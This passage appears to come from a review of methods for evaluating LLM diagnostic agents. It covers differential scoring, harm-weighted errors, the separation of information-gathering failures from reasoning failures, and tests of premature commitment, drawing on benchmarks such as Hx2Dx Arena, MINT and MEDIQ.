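- **The combinations are synthetic.** The generator mostly adds the findings of one disease to those of another, whereas real diseases can mask or worsen each other. For DDXPlus, a language model estimated which diseases tend to occur together.
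- **The failure analyses mainly cover GPT-5.6 on DDXPlus.** The comparison with the decision tree involves only seven respiratory diseases.
- **All six models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.** Kesmen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models lost as much accuracy in long conversations as others did, but they didn't test this on their own cases.
- **Some candidate labels overlap.** The DDXPlus list includes both influenza and upper respiratory tract infection, so a reasonable answer can count as a wrong one.

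The pattern of failures is better established than the percentages, which could look quite different for an agent with reasoning turned on.

### Strong final diagnoses, weak differentials

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, studied the other kind of incompleteness. They tested 21 models, the newest of which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, without interviewing anyone, and answered select-all-that-apply questions about the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students scored the 16,254 responses, from three runs per case, against the manual's answer key.

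HealthDay (2026) reports that every model failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions, while failure rates for final diagnosis were below 40%. Any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, reports that the models' accuracy on final diagnosis was above 90% when they had all the relevant information.

The contrast is real, but the scoring exaggerates it because full credit required every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only about 20% of the time. In a regression on accuracy, which seems to give partial credit, differential questions scored only 0.21 below final-diagnosis questions.

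Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. Their failure rate can't establish that, because a list counts as a failure whether it omits a disease or includes an extra one, and the models in *CLIMB* often made both errors. The study also left optional reasoning settings off, and the cases are public, so models may have seen them in training.

Rao and colleagues combine a model's accuracy on the five question types into an index, PrIME-LLM, by plotting the five accuracies as the corners of a pentagon and measuring its area. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than the 0.81 to 0.90 for plain accuracy. Much of the extra spread arises because the area grows with the square of the accuracy. The two measures ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), so an evaluator interested in differentials learns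 more from the separate score for differential questions.

### Scoring a differential list

The most common measure is top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition appears among the agent's first *k* entries. *H-DDx* (2025) criticizes this measure for ignoring every other entry on the list and for treating a clinically close miss as no better than a distant one. It instead places diagnoses in a disease taxonomy and gives partial credit for related conditions. However, an agent that misses a dangerous condition should not get partial credit for listing a related one. Migraine and a brain hemorrhage can both cause headache, but suggesting one does not replace considering the other.

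Top-*k* accuracy also needs a limit on the number of diagnoses, or an agent can score well by listing everything. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) allows at most seven diagnoses per attempt and measures precision and recall against a human-written differential. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test on emergency patients, illustrates the problem of listing too many. Its reference answers contain about 1.4 diagnoses per patient, but models without special training listed between 1.76 and 6.0. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall (0.83) but one of the lowest precisions (0.17).

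An experienced clinician working from the same records also listed more diagnoses than the reference, with a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.20. The reference contains only the diagnoses that the hospital eventually coded for billing, so a disease that the doctors sensibly considered and then excluded counts as an error. To penalize long lists fairly, the evaluator needs a reference that includes the acceptable alternatives as well as the final diagnosis.

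Dangerous conditions deserve their own score. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) combines the rates at which an agent rules severe diseases in and out, using a harmonic mean. This mean stays low if either rate is low, so an agent can't do well by listing every severe disease or by listing none. The rubric in *ClinDEF* (2025) gives a differential up to ten points, but zero if the agent fails to consider the most dangerous explanation, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache. The same rubric also gives six points to a list of two diagnoses that lacks a condition the doctor must not miss, so one grader could give such a list zero and another could give it six.

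For the patient with the three-week headache, a key might accept giant cell arteritis, migraine, tension-type headache and subdural hematoma (a slow bleed beneath the skull), and mark the arteritis and the hematoma as dangerous. Three invented agents might then score as follows:

| | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, in order | Giant cell arteritis, migraine, tension-type headache | Migraine, tension-type headache, subdural hematoma, giant cell arteritis | Twelve conditions, including all four in the key, with giant cell arteritis second |
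| Correct condition in the top 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous conditions included | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Acceptable entries | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 |

P and R pass under top-3 accuracy, although P would leave a bleed unexamined and R's list is too long to act on. Q also passes under top-4 accuracy.

The key also has to fit what the agent knew at the time. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) would ask graders to judge inferences on the evidence available at that point, using criteria that clinicians have reviewed for each case, and to flag safety-critical errors separately. Nobody has tested whether graders using this rubric agree. Judging by the available evidence still matters for interviews. If agent P had asked about head injuries and blood thinners and obtained a scan that excluded a bleed, the hematoma would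 no longer belong on its final list.

### Weighing a miss by its consequences

Missing migraine and missing giant cell arteritis are equal errors on a recall score. Chouayfati and colleagues propose classifying errors by the harm they could cause:

| Tier | Definition | Example for the headache patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct harm | The agent recommends a treatment that is contraindicated for the true disease | A drug that is dangerous for someone with an undetected bleed |
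| 2. Delay of care | The agent diagnoses a minor condition when the patient has a time-sensitive emergency | Tension-type headache when the patient has giant cell arteritis |
| 3. Instructional failure | The agent omits critical advice | The right suspicion, but no advice to seek care urgently |

The tiers describe how an error does harm more than how much harm it does. A delay that blinds a patient does more harm than many contraindicated drugs do. An evaluator who turns the tiers into weights should therefore also rate the severity of each error, and publish the number of errors in each tier so that readers can apply their own weights.

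The definitions also leave gaps. Unnecessary steroids for a tension-type headache could do harm without being strictly contraindicated. *MTDiag* treats a match with one of the patient's secondary diagnoses as a near miss consistent with the case. The harm tier should override that rule when an agent names a patient's long-standing high blood pressure but misses the arteritis.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed hospital cases in stages and rated the potential harm of every decision an AI system made from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), counting omitted actions as well as harmful ones. Each decision took the rating of its worst element, so good recommendations couldn't offset a dangerous omission. The study used 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese hospital and tested systems including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable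 diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Most of the failures were omitted urgent actions or premature closure.

A language model did the initial rating, and physicians rated a sample to correct the overall rates. The model's ratings differed most from the clinicians' on potential harm, so an evaluator who automates only part of the scoring should leave the harm ratings to clinicians.

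## Separating poor questioning from poor reasoning

An evaluator can't tell from a wrong diagnosis alone whether to fix the agent's questioning or its reasoning. An agent that diagnoses giant cell arteritis as a tension headache may never have asked about jaw pain, or it may have been told about the pain and ignored it. Two controlled comparisons help separate these failures. In one, the agent diagnoses the same case from the complete file and from its own interview. In the other, several models diagnose from the same transcript.

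### The same case, whole or by interview

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) showed early on how much a model's accuracy can fall when it has to interview the patient. Its test, CRAFT-MD, turned 2,000 written cases into interviews with a simulated patient. All four models did worse in the interviews. When GPT-4 had no answer options to choose from, its accuracy fell from 48.6% on the written cases to 26.4% in the interviews.

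Some of that loss might come from the format, because a conversation scatters the facts over many turns. To test this, Johri and colleagues had a model rewrite each interview as a single paragraph and had GPT-4 diagnose from that. Its accuracy was 27.2%, hardly any better than from the conversation. With four answer options, the rewriting recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 percentage points that GPT-4 had lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from facts that never came out in the interview, or that became vaguer in the patient's everyday words.

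Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same drop. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 468 cases and found an average drop of 12.75 percentage points. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, found drops of 13 to 39 points in another 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

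### Hx2Dx Arena

Ravenda and colleagues ran the comparison on seven models with their 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each interview opens with one sentence that states the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. At each turn, the agent can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or state a final diagnosis, which ends the interview. After 50 turns, it must give a diagnosis. In the static version, the agent gets the same opening sentence plus everything the patient could have told it and every recorded result, including the images.

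The gathering loss is a model's static accuracy minus its interactive accuracy. It ranged from 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points.

| Model | Complete file | Own interview | Gathering loss (points) | GLM's interview | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% | 15% |
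| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% | 65% |

GPT-6 Luna ranked first of the seven models when it had the complete file but third when it had to conduct the interview, so choosing a model by its complete-file score would not have produced the best interviewer.

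The last two columns come from a transcript transfer. Ravenda and colleagues removed the diagnoses from the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the model with the highest interactive accuracy. They then loaded each interview into the other models as if those models had asked the questions, and had them name the disease. All six were more accurate than with their own interviews, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4.

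### Where GPT-6 Luna lost its points

GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 56.3% with GLM's interviews, and it reached 83.9% with the complete file. Better questions thus closed 8.9 points of the 36.5-point gap, about a quarter, and left 27.6. GPT-6 Luna failed 16.1% of cases even with the file, so better questions alone probably wouldn't have helped there. These are differences between totals, and GPT-6 Luna may have solved some cases by interview that it failed from the file, so an evaluator should also compare the outcomes case by case.

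Ravenda and colleagues conclude that weak interactive performance is mainly a failure to gather evidence. This conclusion fits the three small models, which recovered about two-thirds or more of their loss. For GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whether it holds depends on what caused the loss they did not recover.

Much of the remainder is probably evidence that GLM also failed to obtain. GLM gained 25.3 points when given the complete file, which suggests that its interviews missed a lot. Some of the remainder may come from the difficulty of reading a long exchange instead of an orderly file, although the CRAFT-MD summaries suggest that this effect is small. GLM's choice of questions could also lower other models' scores. For example, GPT-6 Luna might have asked about a disease that GLM's questions didn't cover, but it has to make its diagnosis from GLM's interview.

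The 8.9 points are also not purely the result of better questions. GLM's transcripts included its written interpretations of the images, so the other models received some of its reasoning too. This may have helped the small models most. Reviewing a finished interview afresh might also improve a diagnosis, whichever model asked the questions.

A few more runs would narrow down the possible explanations. Replaying each model's own interviews in the same way would measure the effect of rereading them afresh, and rewriting GLM's interviews as case files would measure the effect of the format. Adding the history that GLM missed, and then the test results it missed, would show which of these findings remove the gap.

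### Swapping both roles

Other evidence points toward reasoning. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) used one model to ask the questions and another to diagnose, then swapped them. The table gives the average accuracy over five sets of 200 cases.

| | Qwen2.5-7B diagnoses | GPT-5-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B asks** | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini asks** | 27.1% | 51.5% |

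Changing the model that made the diagnosis moved accuracy by 24 to 32 points, while changing the model that asked the questions moved it by less than 7. The most accurate pair used the much weaker model to ask the questions.

Splitting the roles doesn't fully separate questioning from reasoning, though, because the diagnosing model also assessed whether the evidence was sufficient and identified what was missing for the questioner. When GPT-5-mini took over the diagnosing role, the share of relevant evidence that Qwen2.5-7B obtained rose from 46.0% to 63.9%, so a strong diagnosing model can evidently improve the questions as well.

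Poor use of evidence also showed up in two studies. Kesmen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the full record, and it still missed most two-disease combinations. Niu and colleagues found only slightly better diagnoses in cases with sufficient information. Agents differ in how much of their error comes from poor questioning and how much from poor use of evidence, so evaluators have to measure this for the agent they are testing.

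### Wrong interviews were not shorter

For most models in *Hx2Dx Arena*, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were typically one to a few turns longer than the rest and included about one more test. If the agents failed because they asked too little, those interviews should have been shorter. Accuracy showed no clear relation to interview length across models either. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracies differed by almost 22 points.

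Failed interviews are slightly longer, probably because the cases are difficult and an agent that can't find an answer keeps looking. Length is therefore a poor predictor of failure. Checking only the shortest interviews would turn up few extra failures, and checking only the longest might mostly turn up difficult cases. A long interview can also involve premature closure, because an agent can settle on a disease at the third question and use the next forty to confirm it.

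Extra questions can still help. When Mohamed and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed, accuracy typically leveled off only after 6 to 12 turns. They also had three resident physicians interview the same simulated patients in 60 hard cases. The physicians averaged 48% accuracy in about 7 turns, while five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 27% in about 12. The physicians seem to have asked fewer but better questions.

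### How far to trust the gathering loss

Ravenda and colleagues count a diagnosis as a success if it names the right kind of disease but lacks the detail in the published report. They argue that such an answer still sends the patient to the right specialist, and that the missing detail often depends on a test done late in the work-up. That is reasonable for a working diagnosis, but it inflates the scores of the small models, whose successes were mostly of this kind (67% to 76%). If only fully correct answers count, interactive accuracy falls from 54.4% to 36.6% for GLM 5.3 Flash, from 47.4% to 27.6% for GPT-6 Luna and from 25.7% to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The top four models stay in the same order. An evaluator should report accuracy under both definitions of success, and calculate the gathering loss for each.

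Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, plays the patient, looks up the test results and grades the diagnoses, and it is also one of the seven agents under test. As grader, it may favor answers worded like its own, although it finished only fourth. Its mistakes as patient and record keeper are a less obvious problem, because they affect only the interviews. If an agent requests a scan under an unusual name and Gemini wrongly reports it as unavailable, the agent loses evidence that the static version would have supplied, and the gathering loss grows even though the agent requested the scan.

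The static version also includes test results that may be enough for a diagnosis on their own, as Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge. An agent given a biopsy report only has to read it, but an agent conducting an interview must first suspect the disease strongly enough to request the biopsy. Part of the gathering loss may therefore come from failing to order one decisive test rather than from taking a poor history. A second static version without those test results would separate the two causes.

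Memory could similarly widen the gap between the static and interview versions. Ravenda and colleagues expect interviews to reduce the advantage of having seen a case in training, because the agent never sees the whole case at once. In the static version, that advantage remains. If a model recognizes a published case from the complete file but not from a one-sentence opening, the accuracy it gains from memory counts as gathering loss.

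Finally, published cases are unusually hard, so the loss from having to gather information may be smaller for ordinary illnesses. In tests by Long and colleagues, GPT-5 lost 19.5 percentage points on exam-style cases (from 97.5% to 78.0%) and 38 on rare diseases (from 75.0% to 37.0%).

### Agents that stop requesting results

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) measures how much of the available information each model obtained, because counting turns gives a wasted question the same weight as a decisive one. A hematologist wrote 20 complex blood cancer cases for the study, and seven other specialists reviewed them. Each case has three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in the hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In every round, the agent requests one item per turn until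 it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five instances of GPT-5 Mini grade the answers by majority vote.

The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. In each of the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last round they obtained only 26%, even though the genetic results that guide treatment became available then. The average number of requests per round fell from 7.5 to 4.2 and then to 1.8.

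Models that obtained more of the information scored higher (r = 0.69), and the amount obtained statistically accounts for nearly half of the variation in scores. Requesting more might not have raised a given model's score, because better models may be better at both questioning and reasoning. The study has no static version that could settle the question. In the test by Mohamed and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 had the highest interactive accuracy (42%) after obtaining only 14% of the recorded information, so which information an agent obtains probably matters more than how much it obtains.

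Braitsch and colleagues also looked for anchoring by comparing the diagnoses in the first and last rounds. In 323 runs, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, and in 212 of those (66%) the last one was too. But 156 of the 307 runs that started with a correct diagnosis (51%) ended without one. Most of these declines reflect a stricter answer key. By the last round, an agent had to give the genetic subtype and risk group, so one that answered "acute myeloid leukemia" throughout could drop from correct to partly correct. The stricter key also makes the 66% figure ambiguous, because some of those agents may have improved their diagnosis without meeting the new standard.

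The models' written reasoning showed little sign of these problems. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the tested models, scored 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 models. It rated 91% of them high quality and found errors in only 89 of them. The error categories excluded incomplete work-ups, and the grader judged each argument on the information the agent had at the time. An agent that had requested only two results could therefore score well if it reasoned carefully from them.

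### Sorting each failure

Averages measure how much accuracy an agent loses, but fixing the agent requires knowing what went wrong in individual interviews. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, examined the 117 wrong diagnoses that Gemini 3 Flash made in 200 hospital cases. The agent lacked decisive evidence in 50% of them and had the evidence but didn't use it properly in 38%. In the other 12%, the evidence conflicted.

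Mohamed and colleagues categorized 943 failures from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the agent never asked the decisive questions. In 40%, it hedged or suggested more tests when it already had enough evidence to name the disease.

Evaluators can sort their own agent's failures with the transcript, the case file and a few reruns:

1. **List the decisive findings.** A clinician compares the agent's diagnosis with the true one and marks the few findings in the case file that favor the true one. For an agent that mistook giant cell arteritis for a tension headache, these are jaw pain, scalp tenderness and visual changes.
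2. **Run the agent on the complete file several times.** If it usually fails there too, better questions alone won't fix the case.
3. **Search the transcript for each finding.** If the finding is absent and no question or request covered it, the agent *never asked*.
4. **Read the exchange if the agent asked but got no usable answer.** The finding was *asked but not obtained*. If the simulated patient was at fault, fix the patient and rerun the interview instead of counting a failure.
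5. **Add missing findings to the transcript and request a new diagnosis.** If the agent now gets it right, the missing evidence explains the failure. If not, the agent has a reasoning problem as well.
6. **Point out findings that the agent obtained, without adding anything new.** If the diagnosis becomes correct, the agent had *obtained but ignored* the evidence. If it stays wrong, the agent probably *misread* it.

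Here is how the four types might look for the jaw pain:

| Failure | What the transcript shows | What corrects the diagnosis | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | No question about the jaw | Adding the jaw pain | Better choice of questions |
| Asked but not obtained | A question about "jaw claudication", which the patient didn't understand | Adding the jaw pain | Plain wording and follow-up questions |
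| Obtained but ignored | Jaw pain in the patient's answers but not in the agent's conclusion | Pointing out the jaw pain | A review of the evidence before the agent commits |
| Misread | Jaw pain that the agent put down to grinding teeth | Neither | Better medical knowledge or a stronger model |

The reruns in steps 5 and 6 adapt two tests that Dai and colleagues used to find out which evidence could change a diagnosis. They had GPT-5.5 choose between the wrong diagnosis and the right one, then repeated each comparison with the diagnoses in reverse order. An evaluator should use the agent under test instead of GPT-5.5, because another model might handle the same finding differently.

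The reruns need controls, because a request to reconsider can itself change the answer. When Dai and colleagues simply told GPT-5.6 Luna to review its reasoning before answering, its accuracy on the hospital cases fell from 50% to 43%. An evaluator should repeat each rerun several times, test the effect of adding an irrelevant finding, and include some cases that the agent had diagnosed correctly.

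One interview can contain several failures, so the evaluator should record all of them and note which repair was enough on its own. Dai and colleagues also tried both kinds of repair on Gemini 3 Flash during the interviews, using prompts based on earlier cases. Prompts to seek missing evidence raised its accuracy from 41.5% to 43.5%, although missing evidence accounted for half of its failures. Prompts to reconsider the evidence already collected raised accuracy to 47.5%, and the two together raised it to 53.0%. Some of the interviews that lacked a decisive finding probably also had a reasoning failure, which became visible only once the agent had the evidence.

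## Testing whether the agent commits too early

An agent can miss a decisive finding because it asks the wrong questions or because it ends the interview too soon. To test whether it stopped too soon, an evaluator can extend the interview and see whether the conclusion improves. This test makes sense only if the agent could still obtain a decisive finding, so the evaluator should first check that the case file contains one missing from the transcript. Cases that no questioning can settle, such as the exam questions from which Handler and colleagues removed the correct option, need a different test.

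### When has the agent committed?

The simplest record of a commitment is a formal final action, such as the set phrase that ends an interview in *Medmarks*. A program can find it, and it gives every interview an exact stopping point. But the rules around the action affect when agents use it. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a system for taking patient histories, instructs the model to ask at least 5 questions and at most 60, so a cluster of stops at five may include many interviews that would otherwise have ended sooner. If an agent can change its answer later, it risks little by answering early, so its first answer is weaker evidence of commitment.

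Evaluators should also record why each interview ended. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) logs whether its program stopped because only one diagnosis was left, no useful question remained, or it had asked five questions. *MeDxAgent* (2026) plots the turn at which each case ended and shows cases that ran to the 20-turn limit separately, which is sensible because the agent did not end those interviews itself.

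A second method is to look for the first diagnosis the agent names in free text. This needs no special instruction, so it doesn't change the agent's behavior, but the first mention is easy to misread. An agent that asks "This could be a migraine, so do you ever feel sick?" has named a disease while still considering others. Another agent may settle on migraine long before mentioning it. A grader should count a named diagnosis as a commitment only if the agent presents it as the conclusion or gives advice that depends on it. The grader should also note which other diagnoses the agent still considers possible. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), for example, defines a commitment as a leading diagnosis and a set of plausible alternatives.

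In the third method, the evaluator copies the conversation after every turn, asks the agent for a working diagnosis in the copy, and then discards the copy. The interview continues from the original, so the request can't influence it. Asking during the interview itself is easier but may affect what follows. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the model returns a ranked list of five diagnoses on every turn of the consultation. An earlier list may anchor later ones, and writing a list may prompt the agent to ask a question it would not otherwise have asked.

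The working diagnosis shows when the agent's opinion stopped changing. The length of the interview doesn't show this, and it was a poor guide to failure in *Hx2Dx Arena*. A working diagnosis isn't a commitment, though, because the model has to name something in the copy even when it would have asked another question. Evaluators should record both the working diagnosis and the formal stop.

### MINT: one piece of evidence at a time

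Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, studied when eleven models answer. Their benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 multiple-choice cases, mostly from exam-style questions. A language model, Qwen3-32B, split each case into pieces such as the complaint, the physical examination and the laboratory results. The tested models received one piece per turn, over about nine turns on average. The splitting lost little information, since the models scored on average only 0.76 points lower with all the pieces at once than with the original text.

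MINT tests when a model commits to an answer but not how well it asks questions, because a model that waits receives the next piece of evidence without asking for it. In an interview, waiting helps only if the agent asks something useful.

The first of MINT's three tests measures **holding back**. In one condition, the model sees the diagnostic question and the answer options first. After each piece it may wait, answer or change its answer, and its instructions are to wait if the information is insufficient. In the other condition, the question comes after all the evidence. These are the results for the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions:

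| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
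| MedGemma-27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| Med42-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 1.8% | 62.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 53.0% | 58.8% | 8.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 50.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5% | 31.1% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 39.0% |

Across all models and case sources, accuracy was 20.1 points higher when the question came last than it was for models' first answers when the question came first. The largest difference, 62.6 points, was for Med42-70B on 99 dermatology cases. That model answered 99.9% of cases as soon as it saw the question and options, before seeing any evidence, so its gain compares guesses with informed answers. GPT-5-mini answered that early in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

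Fang and colleagues also report that over 55% of answers, apparently GPT-5-mini's, came within the first two turns. Only 18.5% of those answers were wrong, which suggests that the options and opening facts of an exam question are often enough to identify the answer.

The "last answer" and "question last" columns are more informative to compare, because the model has the whole case in both. For the three commercial models and GPT-OSS-20B, the two columns differ by less than three points, so early answers did little or no lasting harm as long as the model could revise them. Med42-70B ended up 10.7 points lower when the question came first, and MedGemma-1.5-4B ended up 24.6 points lower. For models like these, answering early can make the final answer worse even if the interview continues.

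The accuracy figures under "question first" leave out cases that a model never answered. This inflates the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MedGemma-27B, whose first answers were nearly as accurate as their answers to the whole case. If unanswered cases count as failures, their last-answer accuracy drops to about 73% and 38%. Fang and colleagues conclude that waiting to answer improves accuracy, but these two models often reached the end of a case without answering.

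The second test concerns **lures**, pieces of evidence so striking that they trigger an answer. Fang and colleagues took 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, spread each over ten turns and moved the results to turn 2, 5 or 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the turn the results arrived in 75.0% of cases when that was turn 2, 13.9% when it was turn 5 and 8.3% when it was turn 10. When the results arrived at turn 2, the share was 88.0% for diseases whose diagnosis depends heavily on laboratory tests, such as hormonal disorders, and 45.5% for others.

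Part of this decline occurs because GPT-5-mini had already answered many cases by turn 5, and those cases can't produce a first answer later. The share of still-unanswered cases that the model answers on that turn would be a fairer measure. Moving the results hardly changed how often GPT-5-mini's first answer was right (76.8%, 77.6% and 77.1%). The accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points that Fang and colleagues mention matches the gap between asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question first (69.1%) and asking it last (92.4%). The results came late in both conditions, so the drop reflects the timing of the question. The experiment shows that a striking result can change when a model answers, but it provides much weaker evidence that the result makes the answer worse.

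The third test, **self-correction**, compares helpful revisions (wrong to right) with harmful ones (right to wrong). Fang and colleagues report that helpful revisions were up to 10.6 times as common as harmful ones in commercial models. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini made helpful revisions in 20.0% of cases and harmful ones in 1.7%, compared with 6.2% and 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two ratios are similar, but the net gains are 18.3 and 5.6 percentage points. Claude's ratio is also based on about three harmful revisions. Qwen2.5-3B made helpful revisions in 9.6% of cases and harmful ones in 16.0%, so further evidence made its answers worse overall. An evaluator should report both counts and the net gain alongside any ratio.

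### Early compared with what?

MINT doesn't establish how much evidence each case required, so an answer on the second turn may be premature or merely quick. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, supply such a standard by marking the turn at which the evidence singles out one of ten diagnoses. They then sort each case by when the model answered:

| Model | Before the mark | At the mark | After the mark | Never |
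|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 46% | 9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17% | 44% | 8% | 31% |

The models with the lowest rates of early answers left many cases unanswered, as in MINT. Reporting only that rate would make these models look better than they are.

Switching on the models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before responding, made early answers far more common. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3% of cases, and accuracy on answered cases fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. All seven models that Feng and colleagues tested this way answered early in more than 94% of cases. Evaluators should therefore test an agent with the same reasoning setting it will use in practice.

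The mark is strict because the evidence must exclude all nine alternatives. On average, it comes at the 21st of about 26 pieces of evidence, and a doctor would often act sooner. Three language models had to agree on the mark's exact position. If answers up to two turns early count as on time, the early rate for Qwen3.8-27B falls from 36.6% to 21.0%, but for Qwen3-8B it stays at 96.0%.

### A separate decision to answer or ask

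Before each turn, the agent must decide whether to answer or ask another question. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) made this decision a separate step that evaluators could study by itself. The agent starts with a patient's age, sex and chief complaint, and a multiple-choice question. At each turn, the model assesses whether it is confident enough to answer. If it is, it picks an option. If not, it writes a question for the simulated patient in a separate step.

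Li and colleagues found that simply instructing a model to ask a question or answer worked badly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama-3 asked no questions in most cases. Their accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer from the opening facts with no option to ask.

The study compared three forms of confidence check. In the yes/no check, the agent states whether it has enough information. In the numerical check, it gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and answers if the number passes a threshold. In the scaled check, it chooses from five described levels, such as "somewhat confident", again with a threshold. On their own, the three performed about equally well. All improved when the model had to write out its reasons before deciding. Repeating the check and combining the results helped only together with written reasons. With the best combination (five levels,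 written reasons and three repeats), GPT-3.5 scored 50.2% on the exam cases, compared with 42.2% with the plain instruction, 45.6% on the opening facts alone and 55.8% with the full record.

The written reasons helped mainly by improving the questions, because they often included what was missing and were passed to the step that wrote the questions. When Li and colleagues hid the check's output from that step, written reasons no longer gave a clear advantage in deciding when to stop. Evaluators comparing two stopping rules should therefore use the same question-writing step, with the same inputs, for both.

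Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) made the reverse comparison in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, replacing only the question writer in the *MEDIQ* setup and keeping the same stopping rule. Accuracy on 302 health questions rose from 72.5% to 88.1% with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to ask better questions.

Later researchers have looked for something more reliable than a model's own confidence. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of more than 100,000 medical relationships built from World Health Organization guidelines. After each answer from the patient, the system retrieves related facts and shows the most relevant ones to the model, which then decides whether to answer or ask another question. The study compared this system with the older checks on three sets of cases, using GPT-4, written reasons and repeated checks for every method.

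| Stopping check | Accuracy on the three sets | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 58–64% | 2.6–5.0 |
| Scaled | 61–66% | 5.3–6.3 |
| Yes/no | 65–73% | 12.2–13.8 |
| KnowGuard | 72–74% | 5.3–6.5 |

The same model on the same cases stopped after about 4 turns or about 13, depending on how it was asked about its confidence. The stopping point therefore depends on the whole agent, and a result for "GPT-4" is weak evidence of when an agent that uses GPT-4 with a different prompt will stop.

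Dang and colleagues report that, on average, KnowGuard was 3.93 points more accurate than the yes/no check and took 7.27 fewer turns. On the licensing-exam cases, the accuracy gain was only 1.2 points, within the margin of error, so KnowGuard's clearest advantage there is shorter conversations. The grader was also lenient, since it matched each free-text answer to the closest of the original options. When Dang and colleagues removed the ranking step, the agent stopped after about three turns and accuracy fell by three to six points. Unranked facts seem to have triggered early answers, much as laboratory results did in MINT.

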